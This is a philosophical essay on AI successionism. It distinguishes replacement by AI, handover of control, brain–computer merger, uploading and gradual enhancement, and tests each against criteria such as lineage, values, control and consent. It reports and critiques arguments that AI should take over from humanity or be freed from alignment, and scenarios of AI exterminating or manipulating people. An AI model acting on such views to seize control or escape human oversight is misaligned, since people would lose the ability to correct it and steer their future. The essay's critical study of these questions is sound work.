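# Replacement by AI, Merger, Uploading and Enhancement: Which Futures Continue Humanity and Which Replace It

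## What successionists propose, and the outcomes that get confused

Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or desirable for artificial intelligence (AI), or for other minds that come after us, to take humanity's place. In its simplest form, it holds that humans are one stage in the history of intelligence, that a better stage is coming, and that people should let it arrive. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, explains in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that successionists see humans as a stepping stone in the evolution of life. Dan Faggella, a current advocate, argues that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

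The roboticist Hans Moravec was already defending the replacement of people by machines in 1988, but for decades only a small circle shared the idea. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) recounts that the idea had its own symposium in 2025, called Worthy Successor, and that an October 2026 post by Elon Musk describing humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence drew more than five million views. By late November, the heads of rival AI companies were arguing in the general press over whether people should hand society to AI at all. The Straits Times summarises the dispute in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

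Much of that argument goes wrong because people use the word "successor" for outcomes that have little in common. The word can mean a machine that wipes out its makers, but some people also use it for a great-grandchild with edited genes.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, puts the threshold at the point where ordinary measures such as IQ tests stop being meaningful. Most people in the field now expect superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo (2026) wrote in the essay *Handing over humanity* that some people there thought this was only a few months away. Eden also points to a different route,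 in which people amplify their own intelligence until they outgrow the old measures. A being with capacities far beyond any present human's is usually called "posthuman", whether it began as a person or as a program.

Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who treats alignment as the central problem of advanced AI, ahead of intelligence itself. Alignment can fail even if the AI is not hostile. Eden reports that nearly all careful writers on the subject dismiss the robot uprising seen in films and worry instead about a system that pursues some goal of its own and is indifferent to people.

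Alignment does not determine who is in charge. An aligned AI might take instructions from people every day, or it might run the world on their behalf because they once asked it to. Some successionists reject alignment itself. According to the journalist Sigal Samuel, whose definition Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, they think it is wrong to align AIs with human values because the AIs could become our moral superiors.

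### Five outcomes

The word "successor" most readily suggests displacement by de novo AI, which engineers build from scratch without altering or copying a person. Suppose companies build systems that run laboratories, factories and armies better than people can. Within a few decades the machines direct nearly everything. The human population falls, perhaps through violence, perhaps because land and energy go to uses that don't feed people. Ships eventually leave for other stars with no people aboard, and none of the machines that remain was ever a person or the child of one. Torres compares this to an invasive species let loose on an island. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, sees the same prospect as humanity's purpose. She writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the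 main system.

In a handover, humans stay alive but give AI lasting control over the future. People are healthy, see their friends and have everything they need, but an AI that they once judged trustworthy decides what gets built, which laws hold and where civilisation is heading, and no election can change its course. Teslo calls these people "comfortably maintained inhabitants". Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read in Silicon Valley, has described several versions of a handover. Teslo takes him to favour the most complete one, in which humans build a godlike AI, make sure that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

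Almost everyone who uses AI delegates something to it, so a definition of handover must distinguish it from ordinary delegation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, observes that an ordinary coding session already leaves some decisions to the AI. Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person can have control at one level while lacking it at another. After a handover, people still choose their dinner and their friends, and probably get both more reliably than people do now, but they have lost the power to set goals for their society and cannot take it back.

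A brain–computer merger joins a living brain to AI so closely that the two work as one system. A lawyer, for example, might have electrodes in her cortex that connect her to an AI at all hours. When she tries to recall a contract, the memory comes from a data centre. The AI also does part of the work of weighing an offer, and she experiences this as her own thinking. She keeps her body and her name, but she could not easily say where she ends and the software begins. According to Torres, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has argued that merging with machines is the only way "we" will survive the arrival of superintelligence.

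An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a working software copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer, without the original body. To make one, a technician could preserve a dying man's brain, scan its cells and the connections among them, and run the result as a program. The program would answer to his name, remember his wedding and ask after his daughter. It might think a hundred times faster than he did, and someone could start a second copy. The idea has serious adherents among the people building AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that uploads carry risks but "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres notes that Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too early.

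Gradual enhancement raises the capacities of living people or their children a little at a time, by biological or technical means. One generation of parents might select embryos for resistance to disease. Their children might edit genes for memory and take drugs that add forty years to life, and their grandchildren might regard both as routine and go further. After enough generations, the descendants may differ from present humans as much as we differ from earlier apes, though each of them will have had parents. Even the essay *why i am not a successionist* allows extremely gradual improvement of humans, provided that each generation endorses the next and there is no moment when one group replaces another. Enhancement may not stay gradual, however, since Amodei thinks that AI might deliver a century of medical progress in a few years.

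Merger, uploading and enhancement differ from displacement and handover in that people are supposed to become the beings that control the future, rather than build them. Eden found the same division in how writers used the word "singularity", the name for the moment when superintelligence arrives. Some used it for AI that threatens human existence, others used it for humans who overcome disease and old age, and newspapers mixed the two up. The outcomes can also occur together. In the future that Torres attributes to much of Silicon Valley, an aligned superintelligence comes first, and people then use it to merge, upload themselves and join it.

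### Transhumanism and successionism

Transhumanism is the view that people should be able to change themselves radically through technology, such as by living far longer, thinking better, or perhaps doing without a body. Successionism is a view about who should have the future, and its preferred successor need not derive from any human body or mind. Someone can hold either view without the other, but the two can sound similar. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes an exchange in which a newspaper columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that the columnist remarked on it, then said yes and called for technology that would let people change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. Taken at his word, Thiel gave a transhumanist answer, but his hesitation alarmed people.

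People confuse these outcomes partly because "posthuman" can mean either a transformed person or a machine. A bigger reason is that many of those who worry most about human extinction came out of the same technology-loving circles as those who welcome it. *transhumanism and ai toward prosperity or extinction*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that technophiles founded AI safety because they wanted highly intelligent AI without the catastrophe, and that calling them anti-technology is like calling a civil engineer anti-bridge. Critics also often place all these futures on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, presents genetic engineering as the familiar form of a vision whose more dramatic form is a world of intelligence without bodies.

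Torres deliberately groups the two together. Torres grants that many transhumanists reject displacement by machines and want posthumans to be "extensions of us". But Torres says the programme has two steps: create or become a posthuman species, then let that species replace humanity. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, hoping that humans and posthumans will coexist. Torres thinks this is implausible, because unmodified humans would be useless to posthumans while using resources that posthumans could put to other uses. Torres therefore calls both camps "pro-extinctionist".

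The argument is worth taking seriously as a forecast, but it assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them, and people don't treat their own grandparents that way. Even a correct forecast would not establish what transhumanists want. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say that the human species should die out, and calling him a pro-extinctionist anyway judges him by where his hopes might lead.

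### Predicting, tolerating and wanting

A person who says that AI will take over from humanity may be predicting it, tolerating it or hoping for it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control of AI but, by Mowshowitz's account, predicts that they will lose it quickly on the present course. Teslo's essay opens with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies and would tolerate a takeover. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other destination once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everyone dying. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) hopes for a handover, and argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on their own values, once those AIs are aligned and well tested.

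Opponents of successionism tend to object to wanting humanity to be replaced. *why i am not a successionist* treats it as understandable that someone who thought humanity's end was inevitable would take comfort in the survival of other minds. It objects to the demand that people choose that end and be happy about it.

In practice, people mix these attitudes. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), calls succession to AI inevitable and also says that people should not resist it. The second claim does not follow from the first, just as the inevitability of death is no reason to stop seeing doctors. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that an ideology presenting replacement as desirable, heroic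 or inevitable relieves the pain. If he is right, believing that replacement is inevitable can give people the same relief as endorsing it, even if they would never endorse it.

Estimates of how many people hold the handover view can also confuse resignation with support. Teslo, a newcomer, estimates from her conversations that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) reports this figure alongside Teslo's remark that some of the people she met welcome the prospect and others are resigned to it. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) gives the same percentage as the share that "supports" handover, which counts the resigned as supporters.

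The dispute that broke out in November 2026 depends on this distinction. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) attributed to people inside Anthropic the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams does not believe him, and cites Amodei's earlier writing and the statements of colleagues. Mowshowitz does believe him but is not reassured, because he thinks the leaders of the AI companies know that handover is unwanted and have no better plan. If he is right, they may be building towards an outcome they sincerely do not want.

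The first question is which of the five outcomes successionists endorse, as opposed to predict or resign themselves to. The second is whether merging with AI avoids replacement or only leads to it more slowly. Some people who reject succession propose such a merger because, they argue, anyone who does not merge will be left behind. This is the keep-up argument. Both questions depend on the difference between continuation, in which whatever follows still counts as humanity or as the same persons, and replacement, in which humans cease to exist or to matter and nothing carries them on. Six tests are relevant to this difference: survival, personal identity, lineage, inheritance of values, control, and consent.

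## Six tests for telling continuation from replacement

Nearly everyone agrees that humanity should not go extinct, but people mean different things by "humanity". *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) describes two people who both think avoiding extinction is important. One wants to preserve *Homo sapiens*. The other also counts suitable successors as human, and so might not mind if our species disappeared, or might even want something better to replace it. Their disagreement becomes apparent only when someone proposes a successor.

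The word "humanity" stands for several things that people want from the future, so defining it more strictly would not help much. People want to stay alive, they want there to be grandchildren, they want someone to go on caring about justice and music, and they want some say in what happens. These things have usually come together, so few people have had to rank them. Successionists describe futures that have some of them without the others, and each of the six tests isolates one part of what people want.

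### Survival

An outcome passes the survival test if the people alive when it begins live through it. The test concerns individuals, not the species. In its favour, it identifies a harm that almost everyone recognises. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) defines the "consensus view" as the claim that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Even most people who think humanity should end accept this claim, and many of them reject any method that would kill people.

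Torres goes further and holds, with some qualifications, that the suffering and early deaths are all that is bad about extinction, because once the last person has died, nobody is left to be harmed by the absence of humans. Other philosophers think extinction also involves another loss, such as the loss of all future people. Derek Parfit gave this view its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, because only extinction rules out everyone who could have lived later. If he is right, counting survivors leaves out most of what makes extinction bad.

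Some outcomes also pass the survival test even though they look like the end of humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a global virus that takes away people's ability to reason. People could go on eating, sleeping and having children, but nobody could use complex language, write music or make a scientific discovery. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity would have ended even though humans survived.

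### Personal identity

Whether someone has survived depends on what it takes to be that person. Suppose a patient enters a clinic and someone with her face and name walks out. The outcome passes the personal identity test if that person is the patient herself, and not somebody very like her. Philosophers call this relation numerical identity. An adult has it with the baby she once was, despite all the differences, but might not have it with an exact replica of herself.

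John Locke thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. The lecture slides *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading* set out an objection from the philosopher Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he remembers the flogging and captures an enemy standard. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but not the flogging. On Locke's account, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

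Locke's followers can repair the theory with chains of memory. The general need not remember the flogging himself, as long as he remembers being someone who remembered it. Later versions add character and intentions to memory. These overlapping chains are called psychological continuity, which explains why most people can make sense of a story in which someone wakes up in a different body.

The philosopher Eric Olson rejects this account. He defends animalism, the view that each of us is a living organism. *An Argument for Animalism* (Olson 2003) argues for it in three steps. A human animal is sitting in your chair. That animal is thinking, since it has a working brain. You are the thing in your chair that is thinking. So unless two thinkers are sharing the chair, you are the animal. An animal lasts as long as its life processes continue, so you could survive the loss of all your memories,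 and copying them into a computer would not move you there.

Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, reports that defenders of psychological continuity accuse biological accounts of many of the same faults. Some also argue that a human animal constitutes a person without being identical to that person, roughly as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, discusses conjoined twins as another difficulty for animalism, since in some cases two people seem to share one organism.

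Parfit used a series of imaginary operations to argue that both sides expect too much of identity. In one, a surgeon keeps a prisoner conscious and in pain while he wipes the man's memories, gives him Napoleon's and then changes his character to match. The prisoner still seems to have every reason to dread the pain, which suggests that he would survive the complete replacement of his memories and character. In another, scientists replace a person's cells with exact duplicates, in proportions ranging from 1 per cent to all of them. We may be inclined to say that the person survives this too.

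Parfit then combined the two changes. At one end of the range nothing happens to you, and at the other the scientists destroy your body and build a replica of Greta Garbo out of new matter. The replica is clearly not you. Yet it is hard to believe that you would survive a change of, say, 43 per cent but die at 44. Parfit concluded that in the middle of the range there is no answer to whether the resulting person is you. Similarly, when small enhancements add up over many generations, there is no sharp line between a species continuing and being replaced.

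In his best-known argument, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and either half is enough to preserve your memories and character. The two people who wake up cannot both be you, because they are not each other, and there is no reason to favour one of them. Strictly speaking, you no longer exist. But if only one transplant had worked, you would have lived on as that person, and it seems strange that a second success could amount to death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, which you have with both people, matters in survival and identity does not.

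So the personal identity test fails someone who may have lost nothing worth keeping, and running two copies of an upload would raise the same problem. Olson can accept part of Parfit's conclusion. Gurba (2023) explains in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Olson thinks being the same individual is irrelevant to moral responsibility and to concern about one's own future, while psychological continuity may be crucial to both. An animalist could therefore deny that an upload is you and still accept that it preserves what you care about. Gurba disagrees with Olson and argues that any account of identity over time has ethical implications.

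### Lineage

Successors pass the lineage test if they come from humans by birth or by alteration. A child passes, and so does a woman with edited genes or an implant. AI built from scratch fails, unless one accepts the argument that AI systems are humanity's offspring in some wider sense.

A lineage can continue even if the species changes. In phyletic extinction, a species ends by turning into another one, with an unbroken line of parents and children across the change. If our descendants became a new species in this way, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, but no generation need have died without heirs.

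Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes terminal extinction, the permanent end of our species, from final extinction, its end without any successors. An asteroid that killed everyone and left nothing to take our place would cause both. If genetic engineers created a new posthuman species and the remaining *Homo sapiens* later died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same is true if an AI kills everyone, because the AI remains as a successor. Torres calls this "a technological case of parricide". Usage varies, and a commenter at Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* includes the absence of successors in the meaning of "terminal". Torres's wording is more useful here because it leaves a name for the case in which our species ends and something else follows.

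Unlike either term, lineage distinguishes a peaceful genetic transition from a massacre by machines, and people have good reason to care about lineage. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, coming from the particular attachments and projects of the people alive near the end. Finneron-Burns draws a similar point from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It can matter to us whether humans or robots write the symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it might make no difference from the point of view of the universe. This kinship doesn't depend on judging humans to be the best, just as parents don't love their children because they have compared them with all the alternatives.

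Lineage is a misleading test when parents pass nothing else on to their children. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines humans continuing as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that any earlier one existed. The species survives and every child has human parents, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" has gone.

### Inheritance of values

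An outcome passes the values test if the successors care about what we care about. The best defence of this test is that a species boundary is a poor guide to what is worth keeping. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that we should not fixate on the human species as such. In her view, it would not matter in itself if our descendants evolved so far that biologists classed them as a different species. She would even accept replacement by AI, or by a rival species that had mutated, as long as the replacements had the intelligence and the sentience (the capacity for experiences that go well or badly) that make humans special.

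People who think this way worry about what Torres calls normative extinction, in which humans leave successors that lack something they ought to have. Many transhumanists would give consciousness as an example. They might picture a world exactly like ours, with concerts, laboratories and crowded bars, in which nobody experiences anything. If value requires consciousness, that world has no value.

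However, a successor could be conscious and intelligent without sharing our values. It might enjoy cruelty, for example. Being made out of human material is not enough either. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) expect that even a superintelligence that destroyed us would incorporate much of what humans had been and done, since humans had created and educated it. But it could do so without caring about what humans valued, just as a forger can know a painter's work well and care only about the money.

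Lavazza and Vilaça want to design heirs in case climate change or incurable viruses bring humanity close to extinction. They propose humanoid robots that learn to imitate our most important characteristics, and they recognize that somebody would have to choose which ones. People disagree about this, and an emergency might leave no time for a democratic decision, so the two suggest letting an algorithm choose. But somebody would have to decide what the algorithm should count as a good choice, so the test still depends on whose values the successors are supposed to inherit.

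The test can mislead even when that is settled. A machine civilisation that killed every human being in a week and then devoted itself to friendship, mathematics and Schubert might have values closer to ours than our ancestors' were, but few people would call the massacre a continuation of humanity.

### Which successors count as "humanity"

Lineage and values can conflict, and the standard definitions of existential catastrophe resolve the conflict differently. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* compares the two best-known definitions, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could end "Earth-originating intelligent life" early, or drastically and permanently ruin its prospects of developing in a desirable way. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

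Bostrom's phrase covers any successor that is intelligent and comes from Earth. Ord starts with humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He extends the word "humanity" to new kinds of moral agents if "we somehow give rise to" them. He therefore requires a successor to be a moral agent and to owe its existence to us, neither of which Bostrom's phrase requires.

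Suppose humans die out and, millions of years later, the descendants of raccoons build cities. Earth-originating intelligent life has reappeared, but humanity in Ord's sense has not, since we did not give rise to the raccoons. Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants" because of cases like this. Bostrom himself has written that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

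The two definitions also give different results for an AI that kills everyone. Torres points out that "humanity" in Bostrom's sense would still exist afterwards, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. In Ord's sense, humanity would still exist only if the AI could respond to moral reasons. Both philosophers could still call the event an existential catastrophe if the AI did nothing worthwhile with the future. For Bostrom, the potential for desirable development would be lost, and for Ord, human potential would be gone.

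Neither definition treats the end of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe in itself. Ord has written that preserving humanity unchanged forever might squander its potential, and Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe.

Other philosophers define humanity differently. Torres quotes a definition by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in which "human" includes our descendants, biological or not, if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By that definition, humanity ends if AI or uploads replace us, even if they can do everything we can. Her definition fits the way many people feel about being replaced. It is less helpful for descendants whose bodies have changed greatly, because it does not specify how much a body can change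 before it stops being human.

### Control

An outcome passes the control test if humans, or beings that continue them, still steer events. This includes setting goals for a whole society, a power people give up in a handover.

The best reason to care about control is that it lets people correct mistakes. An AI might share our values when it takes over but drift from them a century later, or our own views about justice might improve while the AI kept the old ones. People who have kept control can respond to either problem. Control also matters in Ord's account of potential, which he describes as what humanity can achieve through everyone's combined actions. People who live comfortably but can no longer act together on anything important have lost much of that potential.

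But keeping humans in charge is not enough. Greaves includes among the worst possible futures one in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who live after that have very poor lives. Humans would still be in charge, but nearly everyone would have as little power to change the future as they would under a machine.

The definition of control also depends on the other tests. It includes beings that "continue" humans, so we have to decide which beings those are before we can tell whether humanity is in control. If being intelligent and coming from Earth were enough to continue humans, an AI that killed everyone would count as humanity, and the definition would treat humanity as still in control.

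### Consent

An outcome passes the consent test if the people it affects have agreed to it freely, understanding what it involves. Consent matters even to the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity came to an end. According to Torres, Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction", which is roughly one that people do not choose, from a "dying-extinction", in which they choose to have no more children. Both would leave no people, but Benatar accepts only the dying-extinction, which does not require murder.

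Torres then imagines a superintelligence so persuasive that it convinces everyone in the world that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. Torres thinks that people who consider extinction bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves would presumably not object, as long as the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with individual celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

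One can agree with either of them and still say that humanity has ended. Consent affects whether anyone was wronged, but if no humans are left, humanity has not continued, even if everyone agreed to it. It is also hard to know what would count as consent in this story, because when one party can persuade anybody of anything, the other party's agreement is weak evidence of what they want. And even if everyone alive agreed, the people who come later would have to live with the result, and nobody can ask them.

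### Two benchmark cases

We can check the tests against two clear cases. The first is ordinary generational change. Over roughly the next 120 years, nearly everyone now alive will die and their descendants will take their place. Almost nobody would call that replacement. In the second case, an AI with goals unrelated to ours kills everyone. The stock example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which uses the atoms in human bodies as raw material. Torres doubts that anything like this will happen, but it would clearly be replacement.

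| Test | Ordinary generational change | Extermination by an AI with unrelated goals |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Fails | Fails |
| Personal identity | Fails | Fails |
| Lineage | Passes | Fails |
| Inheritance of values | Mostly passes | Fails |
| Control | Passes | Fails |
| Consent | Mostly fails | Fails |

Generational change fails the survival test because everyone dies, and it fails the personal identity test because no newborn is the same person as anyone who lived before. The result on consent is less clear, because many parents choose to have children, but the old do not agree to die and the young do not agree to be born. It mostly passes the values test. A villager from 1726 would be shocked by much of what people now believe about religion and marriage, but would recognise their love of children, loyalty to friends and anger at being cheated. Each generation also learned its values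 from the one before and then questioned them, whereas the paperclip machine's goal has no such connection to anyone's values.

Survival, personal identity and consent therefore give the same result for the arrival of grandchildren as for the murder of everyone on Earth, so none of them can be used alone to distinguish continuation from replacement. Lineage, values and control do separate these two benchmarks, but each gives the wrong result in another case. Lineage fails for the virus that destroys reason, because its victims still have human descendants. Values fail for the machines that love Schubert, because they share ours, and control fails for the permanent dictatorship, because humans remain in control.

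Simple ways of combining the tests don't work. If an outcome had to pass all six to count as continuation, ordinary generational change would fail. If it had to pass only one, a world in which an AI had persuaded everyone not to have children might count as continuation because everyone had agreed to it.

The word "replacement" covers two questions that are better kept separate. The tests of lineage, values and control mainly concern whether humanity continues. The tests of survival, personal identity and consent mainly concern what happens to particular people and whether anyone wrongs them. The answers can differ, since humanity continues through generational change even though everyone now alive dies, and the virus could end humanity without killing anyone.

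## Whether AI systems can count as humanity's descendants

Several defenders of replacement say that AI systems are humanity's offspring, which would let even AI built from scratch pass the lineage test. Hardly anyone thinks it is tragic that their children will one day run the world without them. On this view, replacement by AI is the same kind of generational change, so it need not be a loss. Whether the argument works depends on what makes something a child.

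### Mind children

Moravec named the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to "mature into entities as complex as ourselves". In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser points out that the main division in the tree of life would then be between organic and inorganic life rather than between plants and animals.

Moravec started from the complaint that when people die, only their genes reliably survive, in children and other relatives, while what they have learned may be lost. He thought machines could carry on this mental inheritance without the body. In a passage reproduced in You On AI Field Guide's *Mind Children*, he imagined machines that grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. Rasmus, another reviewer, quotes his promise that what awaits us is "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" future. Yet Moravec also described the human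 race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which suggests a takeover more than an inheritance.

Large language models have made it less metaphorical to call AI systems humanity's descendants. Developers train them on human writing, and their skill at tasks such as drafting a contract or comforting a widow comes from that writing. If most of what parents leave behind is culture, and training transmits culture, then a trained AI looks like an heir. These premises are plausible, but they only establish where the AI's abilities came from. An impostor who studies a family's letters to pose as their missing son also learns everything he knows about them from the family, but that doesn't make him their son.

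A more careful version requires the AI to share our values as well. Adoption supports this version, since adoptive parents can consider a child fully their own without having passed on their genes. But a stranger may share all your values without being your child, so the AI would also have to get its values from us, through something like an upbringing. An AI that did would have a fair claim to be called our child. Whether a particular AI qualifies would then depend on how its training turned out, and being built by humans would not be enough.

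In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson argues that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", however much they differ from us. He thinks an instinct to fight these descendants for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about how ideas spread and evolve, disputes this passage. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that, in evolutionary biology, a descendant is biological offspring. This matters to Hanson's argument because natural selection does not reward care for "descendants" who carry none of your genes. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick cares for the next generation, but this does not help warblers multiply. The same reader complained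 that Hanson gives no reason to care about having AI descendants. Evolution could not supply one anyway, because people who use contraception go against natural selection without doing anything wrong.

Hanson has a better argument, which doesn't rely on biology. Our distant biological descendants may well hold values that we would find repellent, yet almost nobody proposes to control them in advance, so he asks why we should be stricter with machines. People usually answer that AIs are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to want things that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson thinks both answers are mistaken, and he accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it. If he is right, the extra fear of AI is only favouritism towards one's own group.

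Both answers are predictions, though, and if either is correct, the extra fear of AI is not favouritism. We also have some reason to expect AIs to differ from us more than our descendants will. Unless our descendants re-engineer themselves, they will think with something like a human brain, which limits how far they can drift from us. An AI's makers can give it almost any goal, including by accident. Hanson is right that strangeness alone is a poor reason to deny anyone a future, but most people who fear AI have other reasons.

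### Evolving and being displaced

In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery openly defends partiality. She prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits, and she would not want her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She is partial to her species in the same way. An obvious objection is that few people regret that our ape ancestors gave way to humans.

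Panickssery answers with a thought experiment in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Like our own history, this one begins with apes and ends with a wiser species in charge. But in our history every creature was the child of an earlier one and outsiders never replaced a generation, whereas the llamas ended the chimpanzees' line.

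Panickssery says she might accept a simulation that ran her family's evolution very quickly, provided everyone in it lived a full life, so speed does not explain the difference. She values her children for themselves, whether or not they have children.

She also says that biology hardwired this preference into her. But people have hardwired urges to hurt their rivals and are right to suppress them, so biology alone doesn't justify a preference. Hurting rivals has victims, though, and it is less obvious who suffers when people want their own kind to continue.

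The comparison with children also fails because children usually live alongside their parents for decades before succeeding them. They arrive helpless, a few at a time, and spend about two decades learning the family's habits and arguing with them. Their parents eventually die of old age, not because their children displaced them, and a new child does not normally stop its siblings from having children of their own. AI, by contrast, might go from useful to dominant within a few years, in millions of copies, and take the land and energy that human grandchildren would have needed. AIs that grew up alongside people for several generations and left room for human children would be much more like offspring, but they would not have replaced anyone.

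### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Some philosophers think that wanting humanity to continue has victims, the better beings who would otherwise have existed. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) argues that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" once we can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

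Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and ageing. Most people agree that it would be wrong to gain a little now by making life much worse in two centuries. Yet such a policy would also change who meets whom and which children are born, so the people living in the worse world would not have existed without it. None of them would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. The policy must therefore be wrong because it means choosing a lower level of wellbeing over a higher one. Shiller infers that we have the same kind of reason to choose a much higher level when we have to give up comparatively little. Since the resources that sustain humans could sustain happier machines, he concludes that our children should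 be artificial.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial progeny instead of babies, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have the machines for company. He does not want to bar anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether refusing to step aside would be wrong or merely less than decent.

He considers three objections. The first is that hardship gives life depth, and he replies that designers could give the machines the right amount of it. The second is that medicine might perfect humans instead. He expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing an old design, and he adds that even perfect humans would need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity, and he replies that a token number of them in small communities would be enough for that.

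According to all three replies, another being could provide more of what makes people valuable, but kinship does not depend on how people compare with the alternatives. The principle also requires only comparatively small sacrifices, and the end of humanity is a very large one for people who care whether there will be human grandchildren. Shiller acknowledges this attachment but compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

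That comparison makes it hard to defend replacement by calling the machines our children. If favouring one's own kin is a bias, the machines' descent from us is irrelevant, and happy machines from an alien civilisation would have as good a claim to the Earth. If it is legitimate, human children have at least as strong a claim as artificial ones. Shiller could drop the word "progeny" because his case rests on how well the successors' lives would go, but Moravec's and Hanson's cases depend on the claim of kinship.

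In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making them could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. His view is easier to accept because it requires people to give up less, since a reason to have artificial children is not a reason to stop having biological ones.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça propose robot heirs only as a fallback, for a disaster slow enough to leave time to prepare. Their model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. A mother whose daughter is seriously ill plans for Klara to take the girl's place by learning to imitate her. Other robots could study particular people in the same way, copying their posture, tastes and attachments and storing their memories as stories, images and sounds. There would be too few robots for everyone, so somebody would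 have to choose whom to copy, perhaps the young, the artistic or those who had lived through the most.

But AI itself might cause the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that if enough successors were ready, their network might be able to stop a rogue superintelligence. If the network failed, they think the rogue system might itself count as a "super-successor". They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother and had both good and bad descendants. Cain, however, had human parents, so in making the comparison they assume the kinship they need to establish.

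Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, finds neither suggestion reassuring. A network that could stop a rogue AI from interfering with the successors should also be able to stop it from killing everyone, and then nobody would need successors. If nothing could stop the rogue AI, the successors' existence would depend on it, and it might take their computing power for its own use.

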